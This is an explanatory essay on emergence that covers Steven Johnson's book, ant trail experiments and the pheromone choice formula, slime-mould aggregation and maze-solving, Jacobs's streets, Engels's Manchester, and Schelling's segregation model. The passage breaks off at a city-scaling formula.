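# Emergent Behaviour in Complex Systems, from Ant Colonies to Robots and AI

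## Johnson's account of emergence

Emergence occurs when a whole has behaviour or properties that its parts do not have separately. An ant colony keeps its food, its refuse and its dead in separate places, although no ant has a picture of the colony. A city develops rich and poor districts that no official planned. Steven Johnson, an American technology writer and co-founder of the online magazine FEED, brought the idea to a wide readership. In *Emergence*, Johnson (2001) compared ants, brains, cities and software and argued that they all share one pattern.

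### The basic terms

A complex system consists of many interacting parts, and their joint behaviour cannot be worked out from any one part. In a city, for example, a full biography of one resident would not reveal where the slums are. Johnson takes his notion of complexity from Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, who sorted scientific problems by the kind of method they need. Problems with two or three variables, such as the motion of a planet, can be solved with ordinary equations. Problems with millions of variables, such as the molecules of a gas or the deaths a life insurer has to cover, can be solved with statistics, because individual irregularities average out. Between them Weaver saw a large region of "organized complexity", where a moderate number of variables all depend on one another and averaging removes what one wants to explain, such as how a gene shapes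 an adult body. Johnson adds that scientists needed fast computers before they could tackle such problems.

The parts of a complex system follow local rules, which use only the information available where each part is. Serendip Studio's *Emergence by Steven Johnson* explains that a harvester ant's decision to forage depends on how often she meets other ants nearby, not on knowledge of what the colony is doing.

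A level is a scale at which a system shows regularities of its own. In PBS's *Emergence*, the computer scientist John Holland uses chess as an example. Players have names such as "pin" and "gambit" for patterns that several pieces form. These patterns follow the rules of the game, but adding up the rules for the single pieces does not produce them.

Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects that process. In positive feedback, a change makes more of the same change likely. In Johnson's account of nineteenth-century Manchester, for example, bright shop windows on the main streets attracted more bright shop windows and drove the poor out of sight. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does.

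Self-organisation is the formation of order from interactions among parts, without a plan or a leader. A standard example is slime-mould cells gathering into a single body with no cell directing the others. *Emergence in complex networks of simple agents* contrasts such order with order imposed from outside the system, and treats self-organisation as the usual way emergence arises.

### The definition, and the demand that the result be adaptive

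In the book's introduction, which Simon & Schuster offers as an excerpt, Johnson defines emergence as the "movement from low-level rules to higher-level sophistication". Agents on one scale produce behaviour on the scale above, as when residents make a neighbourhood. He added in *Steven Johnson* (Castellani and Powazek, 2002), a public interview on the online forum the WELL, that the parts are not aware of the system's overall state.

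Johnson's main illustration is an imaginary billiard table with motorised balls. Each ball carries a few instructions: swerve left after hitting a solid-coloured ball, speed up after touching the three ball, stop at the eight ball. The balls collide endlessly, and Johnson calls the table complex but not yet emergent. If the collisions then sort the balls into an even-numbered cluster and an odd-numbered one, emergence has begun, because a pattern has formed at the level of the table that no ball was instructed to form.

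Later in the WELL discussion, *Steven Johnson* (Johnson and Bickford, 2002), Johnson distinguished emergence from fads. When thousands of people turned their web pages black to protest against an American internet law, or when a crime wave sweeps a city, a single behaviour spreads but nothing becomes more organised. The formation of dozens of distinct neighbourhoods does count as emergence. This distinction helps, but the definition still depends on words such as "sophistication" and "organized", for which Johnson has no measure, so two observers could look at the same table and disagree about whether it shows a pattern.

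Johnson's definition of emergence includes patterns with no function, but he is mainly interested in those that have one. He writes that a snowflake's intricate pattern has no function, and neither do the two clusters on the table, which are of no use to anyone in the pool hall. If a different set of rules racked the balls into a perfect triangle, ready for the break, he would call the result adaptive, assuming that the table does better with players. He told Castellani and Powazek that the patterns he cares about are often useful, and that every adaptive system has some feedback mechanism that pushes it towards a more efficient state. Evolution supplied that mechanism for ants, and people supply it for some software.

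This condition combines two ideas, usefulness and learning. The triangle of balls is useful, but Johnson also writes that his systems grow smarter over time and respond to changing needs, and a table that racks the balls by a lucky set of fixed rules does neither. In the stricter sense, adaptiveness is a system's ability to change its behaviour through learning, and a system can be useful without it. Whether a system is "good for something" also depends on whom one asks, since Manchester's layout suited its manufacturers very well and its workers not at all. Johnson did consistently distinguish emergence from benefit. When asked about angry mobs, he answered that a mob is a kind of emergent behaviour, as a flock of birds is, but left open whether it is adaptive.

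### What he takes from ants, brains, cities and software

Johnson uses ant colonies as an example of order without a ruler. Deborah Gordon, the Stanford biologist he visits in the first chapter, told him that the queen lays eggs but doesn't direct the other ants; many feet of tunnel and thousands of ants separate her from the workers outside the nest. The A.V. Club's *Steven Johnson* notes that colonies still grow more efficient for up to 15 years, while individual ants live only 12 months. The improvement therefore can't be explained by any single ant's experience.

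Johnson's book covers the brain less than its subtitle suggests. He admitted on the WELL that it has more about ants than about the brain, and that he cut material on how groups of neurons synchronise their firing. He uses the brain mainly as a second example of great complexity without a master plan, and as a model for machines that recognise patterns.

Cities show that emergence can also arise among complex creatures such as people. Manchester grew from about 24,000 people in 1773 to more than 250,000 by the mid-nineteenth century, and for most of that time it was legally a feudal manor with hardly any local government. Friedrich Engels, who came there in the 1840s, found the workers' districts so neatly hidden from middle-class streets that he half suspected a design, though he knew of no town with less of a plan. Johnson attributes the pattern to positive feedback among thousands of private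 choices, an approach he owes largely to the urban critic Jane Jacobs.

Software differs from the other cases because somebody sets the goal. In 1958 the MIT researcher Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a program made of many small recognisers he called demons. Low-level demons respond to shapes such as vertical lines and circles, and higher ones guess letters from those responses. The program strengthens the links between demons after a right guess and weakens them after a wrong one. Holland went further with the genetic algorithm, which generates a population of programs, scores each on a task, and breeds the next generation from the best.

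Johnson's main example is Tracker, a simulation that David Jefferson and Chuck Taylor of the University of California, Los Angeles, ran in the mid-1980s. They released 16,000 virtual ants, each with a more or less random strategy, onto a winding trail of 82 squares and gave every ant 100 moves. An ant's score was the number of trail squares it landed on, and the higher scorers reproduced. After about a hundred generations, one ant scored 82. When Jefferson and Taylor examined a champion's strategy, they found a preference for right turns that they had not programmed. It suited the trail, which began with three right turns.

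### Five design principles

Johnson treats the ant colony as a source of instructions for builders. Kampman (2007), in *"Emergence" by Steven Johnson*, lists the five principles he draws from it:

1. More is different. A colony behaves as a unit only above a certain number of ants, so a builder who tests a handful of parts may see nothing.
2. Ignorance is useful. The parts should stay simple. In a line that Publishers Weekly's *Emergence* quotes, "you don't want one of the neurons in your brain to suddenly become sentient."
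3. Encourage random encounters. Ants find new food, and city dwellers new shops, by stumbling on them. (Kampman's list has "random numbers", evidently a slip, since Johnson spoke on the WELL of "random encounters between agents".)
4. Look for patterns in the signs. Fire ants have only ten signals, according to Woolfson, in *How did the slime mould cross the maze?*, but they also respond to how strong a scent is and how often it comes.
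5. Pay attention to your neighbours. Each part should act on what it meets nearby, because, as Johnson puts it, "local information can lead to global wisdom".

These are rules of thumb for a builder, and they do not specify how many parts are enough or how much randomness is too much. They also do not guarantee a useful result. Feedback matters so much to Johnson's argument because it selects among patterns, and without it a builder who followed all five rules could end up with a snowflake rather than anything useful.

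### What he expected of software and the media

Johnson divided the history of the subject into three phases. In the first, thinkers such as Adam Smith and Engels worked on self-organisation without recognising it as a subject. In the second, researchers began to compare cases across fields and founded centres such as the Santa Fe Institute. In the third, he argued, people began to build emergent systems as well as analyse them, starting in the early 1990s with the city-building game SimCity. In his predictions, he assumed that this third phase would spread.

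Johnson's boldest prediction concerned entertainment. He wrote on the WELL that once every show, record and film was available online around the clock, community filters would replace television networks as the "central organizing principle". His model was Slashdot, a technology news site whose users rate one another's contributions. *Not Exactly the Copernican Revolution*, a review of the book, quotes his expectation that the Web would gather data on what people watch and read, and that consumers would use the data themselves to make communal maps of everything available. Woolfson reports that Johnson wanted the Web as a whole to have feedback circuits and thematic neighbourhoods based on city districts. Publishers Weekly found "whiffs of '90s exuberance" in this part of the book.

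The technical half of the forecast held up well. People choose from huge online libraries at any hour, and software that learns from other users' behaviour makes many of the suggestions. The half about power did not hold up well, because companies own most of the behavioural data and decide how to rank what people see. Some of the old television networks also now run their own streaming services.

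On the WELL, Johnson conceded that user ratings can drift towards groupthink, and suggested instead promoting the posts that attract the strongest responses, both positive and negative. This would give prominence to the voices that people either love or hate, which he counted as a gain for diversity. Social media platforms later gave heavy weight to the reactions a post draws, and the prominence of divisive voices became a standard complaint against them. Johnson correctly predicted the rule's effect but was much too optimistic about its consequences. Aaron's Review of Books' *Emergence* (2021), looking back after twenty years, credits him with a few good predictions, including how unpleasant Twitter would become, but finds that he confuses some of his concepts.

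### A popular synthesis

*Emergence* is a synthesis for general readers. Johnson interviewed scientists and connected their findings rather than reporting experiments of his own. He named Kevin Kelly's earlier book *Out of Control* as an inspiration and said that Jacobs had already done most of the work of bringing cities into the subject. He granted that some of his examples, such as Amazon's book recommendations, are not technically complex adaptive systems. He also acknowledged that readers who knew the field sometimes wished for thirty pages on ants where he gave ten.

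Moving this fast between fields leads Johnson to make a mistake in his introduction. He opens with a slime mould that found the shortest route through a maze in Toshiyuki Nakagaki's laboratory, then treats it as the same creature as *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose separate cells gather into a swarm. Nakagaki worked with *Physarum polycephalum*, which is one giant cell. Woolfson's essay repeats the mistake.

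In the bluntest objection, Emil Memon (2001) complained in the journal *Emergence* that Johnson presents self-organisation as an axiom, with "the enthusiasm of a first love", and tries to prove it any way he can, although the idea is not new. The complaint about novelty carries little weight, because Johnson repeatedly names his predecessors. The complaint about the axiom is harder to answer, because the lack of a leader in all four kinds of system does not show that the same laws govern them, and Johnson's "laws of emergence" are maxims.

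Woolfson, who liked the book better, observed that it uses the mathematics of complex systems as metaphor, and his essay also gives an example of a more exact claim. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman simulated networks in which each component computes an output from its inputs. With one input per component, the network freezes into a few rigid behaviours; with many it becomes chaotic, and with about two it becomes ordered. A researcher could find a real network that breaks this pattern, whereas it is hard to say what discovery would count against "more is different". Johnson did, however, tell Castellani and Powazek that bottom-up methods do not solve every problem, and that cities still need fire departments run from the top.

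Others have since used the word "emergence" for two more demanding purposes than Johnson did. Philosophers and scientists want a test that separates emergence from mere complication, but they disagree about whether the test should concern what an observer can predict or how the system works. In 2015, the legal scholar Ryan Calo borrowed the word from Johnson to describe robots that solve problems in ways nobody foresaw. Johnson based the idea on colonies and cities, but a robot may be a single machine with an owner and a manufacturer, so it is an open question whether the idea applies to robots and who should be responsible for what they do.

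## How ants and slime moulds solve problems without a leader

Ant trails gave biologists an early chance to test an explanation of emergence by counting ants. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) connected a laboratory nest to a food source with a bridge that had a shorter and a longer branch, and recorded which branch the ants came to use. Most colonies ended up using the shorter one, even though no ant could compare the two routes.

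### The double bridge

Manoj and Prasath (2026), in *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective*, summarise the bridge's design and the ant counts. The bridge had two modules, each with a short and a long branch. Both branches left the bridge's axis at 30 degrees, so neither lay more directly ahead of an arriving ant. The second module mirrored the first, which cancelled any habit of turning left or right. Between 317 and 1,043 ants crossed in ten minutes, and a preference became visible four to eight minutes after the bridge was put in place.

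| Long branch relative to short branch | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 26 | 12 colonies settled on one branch, 14 on the other |
| 1.4 times as long | 18 | 15 settled on the short branch |
| Twice as long | 14 | 14 settled on the short branch |
| Twice as long, short branch added after 30 minutes | 18 | 2 switched to the short branch |

If the choice were random, ants would favour the short branch in all 14 trials only about once in 16,000 attempts, so chance doesn't explain their preference for a branch half as long. Some ants did keep using the long branch. The short one carried more than 80 per cent of the traffic in 11 of the 14 trials, and less than that in the other three. When the branches were equal in length, each colony still committed strongly to one, and different colonies committed to different ones. An explanation therefore has to cover both why a colony commits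 to one branch and why it usually commits to the shorter one.

Both answers begin with pheromone, a scent that an ant lays on the ground and that attracts other ants. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which one animal leaves a trace in the environment that prompts the next animal to act. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites add building material where other termites have already put some.

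Stigmergy can work without a scent trail. Workers of the ant *Leptothorax unifasciatus* keep eggs and the smallest larvae at the centre of the brood area and the largest larvae at the edge. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) describes a model in which ants tend to pick up items that aren't near similar ones and drop them where similar items lie. Small clusters grow as ants add similar items to them. The model produces sorted piles, but as of 2000 nobody had confirmed that real ants follow this rule.

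### The choice formula

Jean-Louis Deneubourg, a member of the Brussels group behind the bridge experiments, and his colleagues described what happens at a fork with a formula:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A, and A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch. These counts stand in for pheromone, assuming that every ant leaves the same amount and none evaporates during the experiment. The number k sets how attractive an unmarked branch is. The exponent n sets how sharply ants favour the branch with more marks.

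Goss and colleagues used k = 20 and n = 2. On a fresh bridge, both counts are zero and the probability of choosing A is one half. Because k is large compared with a single mark, one passage along A raises the probability only to 0.52, so the first ants sample both branches. After 30 passages on A and 10 on B, the probability is 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500 / 3,400, or about 0.74. After 100 passages on A and 20 on B, it is 120² / (120² + 40²) = 14,400 / 16,000, or 0.90. Each passage along A makes the next one more likely, which is positive feedback.

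Feedback makes a colony settle on one of two equal branches only if n is greater than 1. Suppose many ants have already crossed, so that k hardly matters, and branch A has 60 per cent of the marks. If n = 1, A attracts 60 per cent of the next ants, so its share stays the same. If n = 2, it attracts 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, so its share rises and it attracts an even larger proportion of the ants that follow.

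The fitted values support such an exponent but differ between experiments. In *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) report that an exponent of about 2 reproduced the results of Deneubourg's 1990 bridge experiment, in which the ants used both branches about equally at first and later chose one. Work on the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, also gave about 2, but an experiment with ants moving in a corridor gave 4. The best exponent thus depends partly on the apparatus, which suggests that it is not a fixed property of an ant's sense of smell.

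Perna and colleagues then studied single ants. They filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena, estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had walked over it, and analysed about 600,000 short stretches of movement. An ant turned towards the stronger side by an angle proportional to (L − R) / (L + R), where L and R are the amounts of pheromone to its left and right. The largest average turn was about 35 degrees. This response corresponds to n = 1 in the formula and is a version of Weber's law, which holds that an animal responds to a difference relative to the total.

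So the colony responds to scent more than proportionally, even though each ant responds only in proportion. Perna and colleagues attribute this difference to random errors in the ants' turns, which are about as large as the biggest response to scent. An ant makes many turns on the way to a fork, and the small pulls towards the stronger side add up while the random errors partly cancel, so a slight difference in scent has become a clear preference by the time she arrives. When Perna and colleagues simulated ants with only the proportional rule, about 70 per cent ended up on one branch of the bridge. That is a weaker preference than in many of the real trials, but the comparison is rough because they had measured the ants' movements in an open arena, and ants on a bridge also follow its edges.

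Other results also suggest that individual preferences are weak. In *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence*, 336 of 570 *Lasius niger* ants (59 per cent) in a Y-shaped maze took the arm with pheromone on it. Almost as many, 321, took the arm that required the smaller turn, so the shape of the path can matter about as much as the scent. In *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, robots that could not detect forks behaved much like Argentine ants when they reached one. An ant therefore need not recognise a fork for its shape to affect her.

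The formula describes well what a stream of ants does at a fork, but it is a poor guide to how each ant decides, because quite different individual rules can produce the same curve.

### Why the shorter branch usually wins

The usual explanation is the difference in travel time. In the model of Goss and colleagues, an ant crosses the short branch in 20 seconds and a branch twice as long in 40. Ants walk in both directions and mark as they go, so each fork receives marks from ants setting out and from ants arriving from the other end. For the first 20 seconds, only departing ants have marked the branches near the fork. Between 20 and 40 seconds, ants from the other end arrive by the short branch and add their marks, while those on the long branch are still walking. The short branch therefore has more marks near the fork, and the feedback increases the difference.

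The same thing happens over the whole trip. Bonabeau and colleagues point out that the first ants to return to the nest with food are those that took the short branch both ways, so the trail is already stronger on that branch when the earliest recruits reach it.

This explanation depends on ants marking the trail in both directions. Aron and Pasteels (1989), in *Spatial organisation in the Argentine ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr* (*Iridomyrmex humilis* is an older name for the species), found that Argentine ants do this, with longer and more frequent marks on the return. *Lasius niger* colonies also pick the shorter path, but Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared models with laboratory results and concluded that two-way marking contributed much less than U-turns by ants that gave up on a path.

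Manoj and Prasath propose a mechanism that does not depend on the delay. They treat foraging as an optimisation problem in which each ant balances the effort of moving against two rewards, one for reaching food and one for being where returning ants are. They put no pheromone into the problem, but their equations yield a quantity that, like pheromone, builds up where returning ants walk and fades at a steady rate. A trail then behaves like an electrical wire whose resistance rises with length and falls with use, so the shorter branch carries more traffic even after the early race is over.

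Their model also predicts that a colony facing equal branches will split evenly, whatever its size, if only returning ants mark. For the colony to commit to one branch at the settings they computed, outbound ants must mark roughly 90 per cent as much as returning ones. Aron and Pasteels found that returning ants mark more, but it is unclear from their summary whether the difference is small enough to meet this condition. Someone would need to measure both rates on the bridge itself.

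### How the same feedback goes wrong

The last row of the table shows a colony failing because of a rule that usually works well. Goss and colleagues offered only the long branch for half an hour, then added a branch half as long. Sixteen of the eighteen colonies stayed on the long one. If 500 ants had passed before the short branch appeared, the formula would give the next ant a chance of 20² / (20² + 520²) of trying it, or about one in 680. An ant that did try it would lay one mark, against 500 on the long branch. The short branch is still quicker to travel, but so few ants use it that the shorter travel time has little effect.

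Bonabeau and colleagues attribute the trap to Argentine ants' trail pheromone, which evaporates too slowly for a colony to abandon an old route when a better one opens. Computer scientists who use artificial ants to search for short tours through many cities avoid the problem by making the artificial pheromone fade faster than is biologically plausible. In a typical program, half of it disappears after each round.

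The original model can't show how permanent the trap is in nature, because Goss and colleagues left out evaporation, reasoning that the pheromone lasts about 30 minutes and outlives the experiment. Manoj and Prasath observe that marks in such a model only accumulate, so a trapped colony can never escape. In their own model, which includes evaporation, a colony eventually does. Their model explains trapping in principle, but at the settings they report it does not reproduce the strongest case, in which real colonies got stuck on a branch twice as long as the alternative. At those settings, a colony can settle on either branch only when the two differ in length by less than about a tenth.

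A trail can also attract ants too strongly. In Manoj and Prasath's simulations, when the reward for following other ants outweighs the reward for reaching food, the ants gather at the strongest point of the trail and stay there. Manoj and Prasath call this the camping phase, and it sets in as the colony grows. They predict it from the equations and report no real colony that camps this way.

Army ants provide a real and deadlier example. Their workers are nearly blind and keep together by following the scent of the ants in front. If rain or an obstacle cuts a group off from the main column, its leading ants may run into the trail of the ants at the back and follow it. The group then walks in a ring, and every lap refreshes the scent. In 1921, the American naturalist William Beebe described one of these circular mills in what is now Guyana. It was about 370 metres around, and a lap took an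 ant about two and a half hours. Ants in a mill can keep walking until many die of exhaustion. Each ant is following the rule that normally keeps the colony together, and none has the information she would need to stop.

Negative feedback can prevent some of these failures. Audrey Dussutour of Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse and her colleagues gave black garden ants a narrow path that forked and rejoined before reaching a sugar solution. Scent drew ants towards the busier lane, which would have jammed if every ant had followed the strongest trail, but crowding pushed ants away from it. Science News' *Road rage keeps ants moving smoothly* reports that the crowded ants redirected themselves before the path blocked.

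### Harvester ants and the rate of encounters

Not all foraging ants rely on a trail to a particular find. The red harvester ants that Deborah Gordon has studied since the 1980s live in the desert of the American Southwest. They collect seeds scattered by wind and floods, so the location of one seed is little help in finding the next. The colony's problem is how many ants to send out. Ants lose water while foraging in the sun and regain it mainly from the fats in the seeds they eat.

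Gordon found that the number of foragers going out depends on the number coming back. A forager seldom returns until she has found a seed, so ants return quickly when seeds are plentiful and slowly when they are scarce. Waiting foragers inside the entrance touch the returning ants with their antennae. A waiting ant goes out if she meets enough successful foragers in a short time, and otherwise stays in.

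Field experiments support the causal claim. When Gordon and her colleagues held back returning foragers for a few minutes, fewer ants left the nest, and the flow recovered after the returns resumed. In 2003 Michael Greene and Gordon tested which part of an encounter matters. They blocked the return of patrollers, the ants that go out first each morning and whose safe return sets off the day's foraging. In their place, they dropped in small glass beads coated with the greasy chemicals from patrollers' bodies. The coated beads brought foragers out if they arrived at the right rate, but clean beads did not. Ants therefore respond to the scent and frequency of contact.

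Harvester ants are less prone to the trap of the double bridge because their encounters leave no lasting mark on the ground. The information from an encounter and its effect last only minutes. Argentine ants can keep to a route for much longer, but sometimes it is the wrong one.

Colonies also differ in how they use the same rule. In a 2013 paper in *Nature*, Gordon reported that some colonies cut back their foraging on hot, dry days much more than others did. These colonies had more daughter colonies, even though they collected less food on those days. Daughter colonies tended to resemble their parents in this respect, which suggests that natural selection can act on how a colony regulates itself. In 2018 Daniel Friedman, Gordon and their colleagues linked the differences to brain chemistry, finding that foragers given extra dopamine made more trips.

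Interaction alone does not fully explain the last result. An ant can judge conditions outside from the rate of encounters, but her physiology affects how many encounters it takes to send her out. Bonabeau and colleagues describe a general version of this idea for the division of labour in insect colonies. Workers with low thresholds take up a task at the first sign of need, which keeps the need from growing, and those with high thresholds join in only if it grows anyway. In this way, a colony can move workers between jobs without anyone assigning them.

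### *Dictyostelium* and the search for a pacemaker

Before *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a cellular slime mould, can find a route, its cells must come together. They live separately in the soil and feed on bacteria. When the food runs out, up to 100,000 of them gather into a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls to a better spot and grows into a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of the cells die forming the stalk.

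Starving cells gather by releasing a small molecule called cyclic AMP. A cell crawls towards higher concentrations of it and releases more when it detects some, so the signal passes from cell to cell in waves. By the early 1960s biologists knew that a chemical drew the cells together, but they assumed that particular cells had to start the process. According to Johnson, Brian Shaffer (whose name he spells Shafer) argued in 1962 that special "pacemaker" cells released the first signal and the others relayed it. No one could find these cells. Every cell seemed equally capable of starting the signal, and for years biologists blamed poor data for the failure to find pacemakers.

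Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist by training, met the applied mathematician Lee Segel in New York in 1968. She had read Alan Turing's paper on how an embryo could develop a pattern with no plan to direct it, and the two of them asked whether the same kind of mathematics would make the pacemakers unnecessary. Their model appeared in 1970 (Johnson gives 1969). The original includes an enzyme that breaks down the attractant. Mathematicians now mostly use a simpler form with two quantities, the density of cells a and the concentration of attractant c:

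∂a/∂t = D∇²a − χ∇·(a∇c)

∂c/∂t = D_c∇²c + fa − gc

In the first equation, cells spread by random movement at a rate D and drift towards higher concentrations of attractant with a sensitivity χ (chi). In the second, the attractant diffuses at a rate D_c, each cell releases it at a rate f, and it breaks down at a rate g.

Imagine an even layer of cells with density a₀, and suppose that by chance one patch becomes slightly more crowded. The extra cells release extra attractant, which draws in neighbours. Meanwhile random movement scatters the crowd and the attractant decays. If the layer is wide enough, the patch grows when

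χ × f × a₀ > D × g

and fades away otherwise. The left side contains everything that strengthens the attraction, and the right side everything that weakens it. A layer of well-fed cells can sit below the threshold and remain even. When starvation makes all the cells release more attractant or respond to it more strongly, the layer crosses the threshold and breaks up into clusters. A chance fluctuation decides where each cluster forms, and the cell at its centre need not differ from its neighbours.

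Keller told Johnson that applied mathematicians found this familiar, whereas biologists kept asking where the founder cell was. The pacemaker view lasted about another decade. Her model showed that pacemakers were unnecessary, but only experiments could show whether real slime moulds had them.

Those experiments have narrowed the meaning of "pacemaker". The 1970 model explains how clusters can begin, but it doesn't include pulses. Real cells signal in pulses a few minutes apart that spread from definite centres. Thomas Gregor and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2010 that the pulses kept coming from the same place while cells moved in and out of it, so no permanent group of special cells runs the centre. They also found that random pulses from individual cells help to start the collective rhythm.

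### *Physarum* in the maze

*Physarum polycephalum*, the slime mould in Toshiyuki Nakagaki's maze experiment of 2000, is a single cell with many nuclei that can cover a large dish, so it has no separate cells that need to assemble. Johnson, who confuses it with *Dictyostelium*, tells readers to look for a reddish orange mass several inches wide on rotting wood. That description fits the plasmodial slime moulds, which include *Physarum*, whereas a *Dictyostelium* slug would be hard to see without a lens. The American Scholar's *Smarter Than Dirt* makes a similar mistake when it describes the maze-solver as individual amoeba cells that stitch themselves together.

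The maze had four possible routes between two pieces of food. As The American Scholar recounts, the organism first spread into every passage, and after a few hours it began to withdraw from the dead ends. In the end its body connected the two pieces of food by the shortest route. Unlike a rat, which would travel through the maze looking for an exit, the organism occupied all the routes and then gave up the poor ones.

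Atsushi Tero, Ryo Kobayashi and Nakagaki published a model of this pruning in 2007. Fluid streams back and forth through tubes in the cell's body. In the model, a tube thickens when a lot of fluid passes through it and shrinks when little does. A dead end carries no flow between the two pieces of food, so it disappears. If two tubes of equal width connect the same points and one is twice as long, the shorter carries twice the flow because it has half the resistance. It then thickens and carries a larger share, which leaves less for the longer tube.

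The interacting parts here are stretches of tube within one cell, so order arises without a leader even though there is only one individual. In the model, how steeply tubes thicken with flow plays a role like that of the exponent in the ants' formula. If tubes thicken in proportion to flow, the shorter tube always outlasts the longer one, even if it starts out thinner. If the response is steeper, the outcome depends on the starting widths, and a long tube that starts out wide enough can outlast a short one, much as the ants' long branch did.

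## Cities and brains as harder cases

Ants suit the theory of emergence because they are fairly simple, much alike and unable to see the colony as a whole. People are more complex and varied, and a resident can study a map of the city, move to another district, or vote for someone who promises to change the city. Like ants, neurons have no view of the whole, but they come in many types, and experience changes the connections between them. Johnson treats colonies, cities and brains as examples of one pattern, so cities and brains test how much the explanation depends on what the parts are like.

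### Jacobs on pavements and neighbourhoods

Jane Jacobs, a journalist who lived in New York's West Village, wanted to know why some crowded old streets were safe while many new housing projects were not. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*, Jacobs (1961) argues that a pavement means nothing apart from the buildings and activities beside it. A street with homes, shops, bars and workplaces has people on it at most hours. They watch one another, mostly without meaning to, and a shopkeeper who wants quiet outside the shop will step in when trouble starts. Because the street feels safe, more people use it, which brings the shops more customers and the street more watchers, a positive feedback loop that the police don't have to organise.

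Jacobs named four conditions for such a district. Mixed uses bring people out at different hours. Short blocks give people several routes, so their paths cross. Old buildings have rents low enough for new businesses, and a dense population provides enough customers to keep them open. The same feedback can ruin a district. In a chapter on the "self-destruction of diversity", Jacobs describes how a popular street attracts more of its most profitable kind of business, until that kind crowds out the variety that made the street popular.

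In her last chapter, Jacobs borrowed Warren Weaver's category of organised complexity, forty years before Johnson did, and concluded that planners had misunderstood what kind of problem a city is. They treated a poor district as a set of averages to improve, and demolished it. Her observations of particular streets make the mechanism believable but don't measure how much safety people add by watching the street.

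The people in her account know what a safe street is and try to keep theirs safe, but none of them arranges the overlap of hundreds of daily schedules that keeps the street occupied from morning to midnight. So the parts of an emergent system can be intelligent, as long as none of them plans the overall pattern.

### Engels's Manchester

Johnson's own urban example, Manchester, is weaker. Engels gave ordinary reasons why the city hid its poor: shopkeepers needed premises on the main roads, and land near those roads cost more. Johnson adds that a city is a "pattern-amplifying machine", whose neighbourhoods show residents what other people have chosen and so affect residents' next choices.

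Johnson, however, claims more than Engels supports. In the passage Johnson quotes, Engels attributes the separation to tacit agreement "as much as" to conscious intention, but Johnson writes that it came about without conscious intention.

The pattern itself is now in doubt. Chung (2025), in *Proximity and Segregation in Industrial Manchester*, analysed individual census records from the nineteenth century and found that the early Victorian city was much more mixed than its reputation suggests. According to the University of Cambridge's *Mixed-up in Manchester*, more than 60 per cent of the buildings housing the wealthiest classes also housed unskilled labourers. Work, shopping, church and the pub separated the classes far more than where they lived.

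Engels may still have described accurately what a visitor saw from the main roads. But the feedback Johnson describes would explain a sorting of homes, and there is little sign of that sorting in the census. Daily routines might also have become separated without a plan, but that would need a different explanation, since employers set working hours and churches had their own rules.

### Schelling's model of segregation

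In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) gave a more exact account of how neighbourhoods might sort themselves. He placed two kinds of counter at random on a board and left some squares empty. A counter's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares. If fewer than half of them are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. The rule does not take into account where other counters will move later.

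A board of 15 squares is enough to show the process. It holds six households of type A, six of type B, and three empty squares marked with dashes. Households take turns row by row from the top, left to right. If two squares tie, the household picks the upper one.

| Row | Start | After six moves |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A B A – B | A A – B B |
| Middle | A A – B A | A A A B B |
| Bottom | B – B A B | – A – B B |

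Seven households are discontented at the start. The first is the B in the second square of the top row, whose four neighbours are all A. It moves to the empty square in the same row, where two of its four neighbours are B. The A beside its old home has only one A among its three neighbours, so it moves into the square the B left. The A at the right of the middle row moves to that row's empty square, and the B in the bottom left corner moves into the square this A left.

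The B in the middle of the bottom row is also discontented, but at first no empty square would satisfy it. When the A to its right moves to the second square of that row, the B takes that A's place. The B in the bottom right corner starts out discontented and becomes content without moving, because its neighbours have changed.

The number of neighbouring pairs of the same type rises from 8 of 22 at the start to 22 of 25 at the end. Every household would have accepted an even mixture, yet only one A still has any B neighbours. Each move adds a household to a group of its own type and takes it away from households of the other type, which makes the next move in the same direction more likely. This feedback resembles that of an ant trail, although here it produces a separation that no household sought.

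Schelling's larger boards behaved similarly. On one with 138 counters, about half of each counter's neighbours were of its own kind at the start, and roughly four-fifths or more were at the end. The number of counters with no unlike neighbours rose from 13 to 54. The order of moves changed the details of the final pattern but not its general character.

The degree of separation depended heavily on the strength of the preference. When the rule required about a third of a counter's neighbours to be like it, the separation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. When the rule required half, the ratio was at least four to one. The claim that any preference, however mild, will divide a city is therefore too strong.

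The outcome also depends on the rule for moving. When Schelling gave his counters both a lower and an upper limit on like neighbours, he got intricate mixed patterns. But Pancs and Vriend (2003) found that if each person takes the best place available, a population can segregate even when everyone strictly prefers perfect integration. *The Schelling model of segregation*, a page accompanying one computer version, notes that changing the test for an acceptable new home can dramatically change the outcome.

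The model shows that strong separation can arise without strong prejudice, but not that any real city divided in this way. Schelling left out organised exclusion and the sorting of rich from poor, and he allowed that his mechanism might rank third in importance. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with the origins of American racial segregation. In the United States, property deeds barred black buyers, and federal mortgage rules favoured all-white districts. Schelling himself warned that one can't usually infer people's motives from the overall pattern, so a segregated map is no evidence that the residents' preferences are mild.

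### Do bigger cities follow a law?

Jacobs and Schelling both explain patterns inside a city. A group that included the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West looked instead for regularities across whole cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes using the formula

Y = Y₀ × N^β

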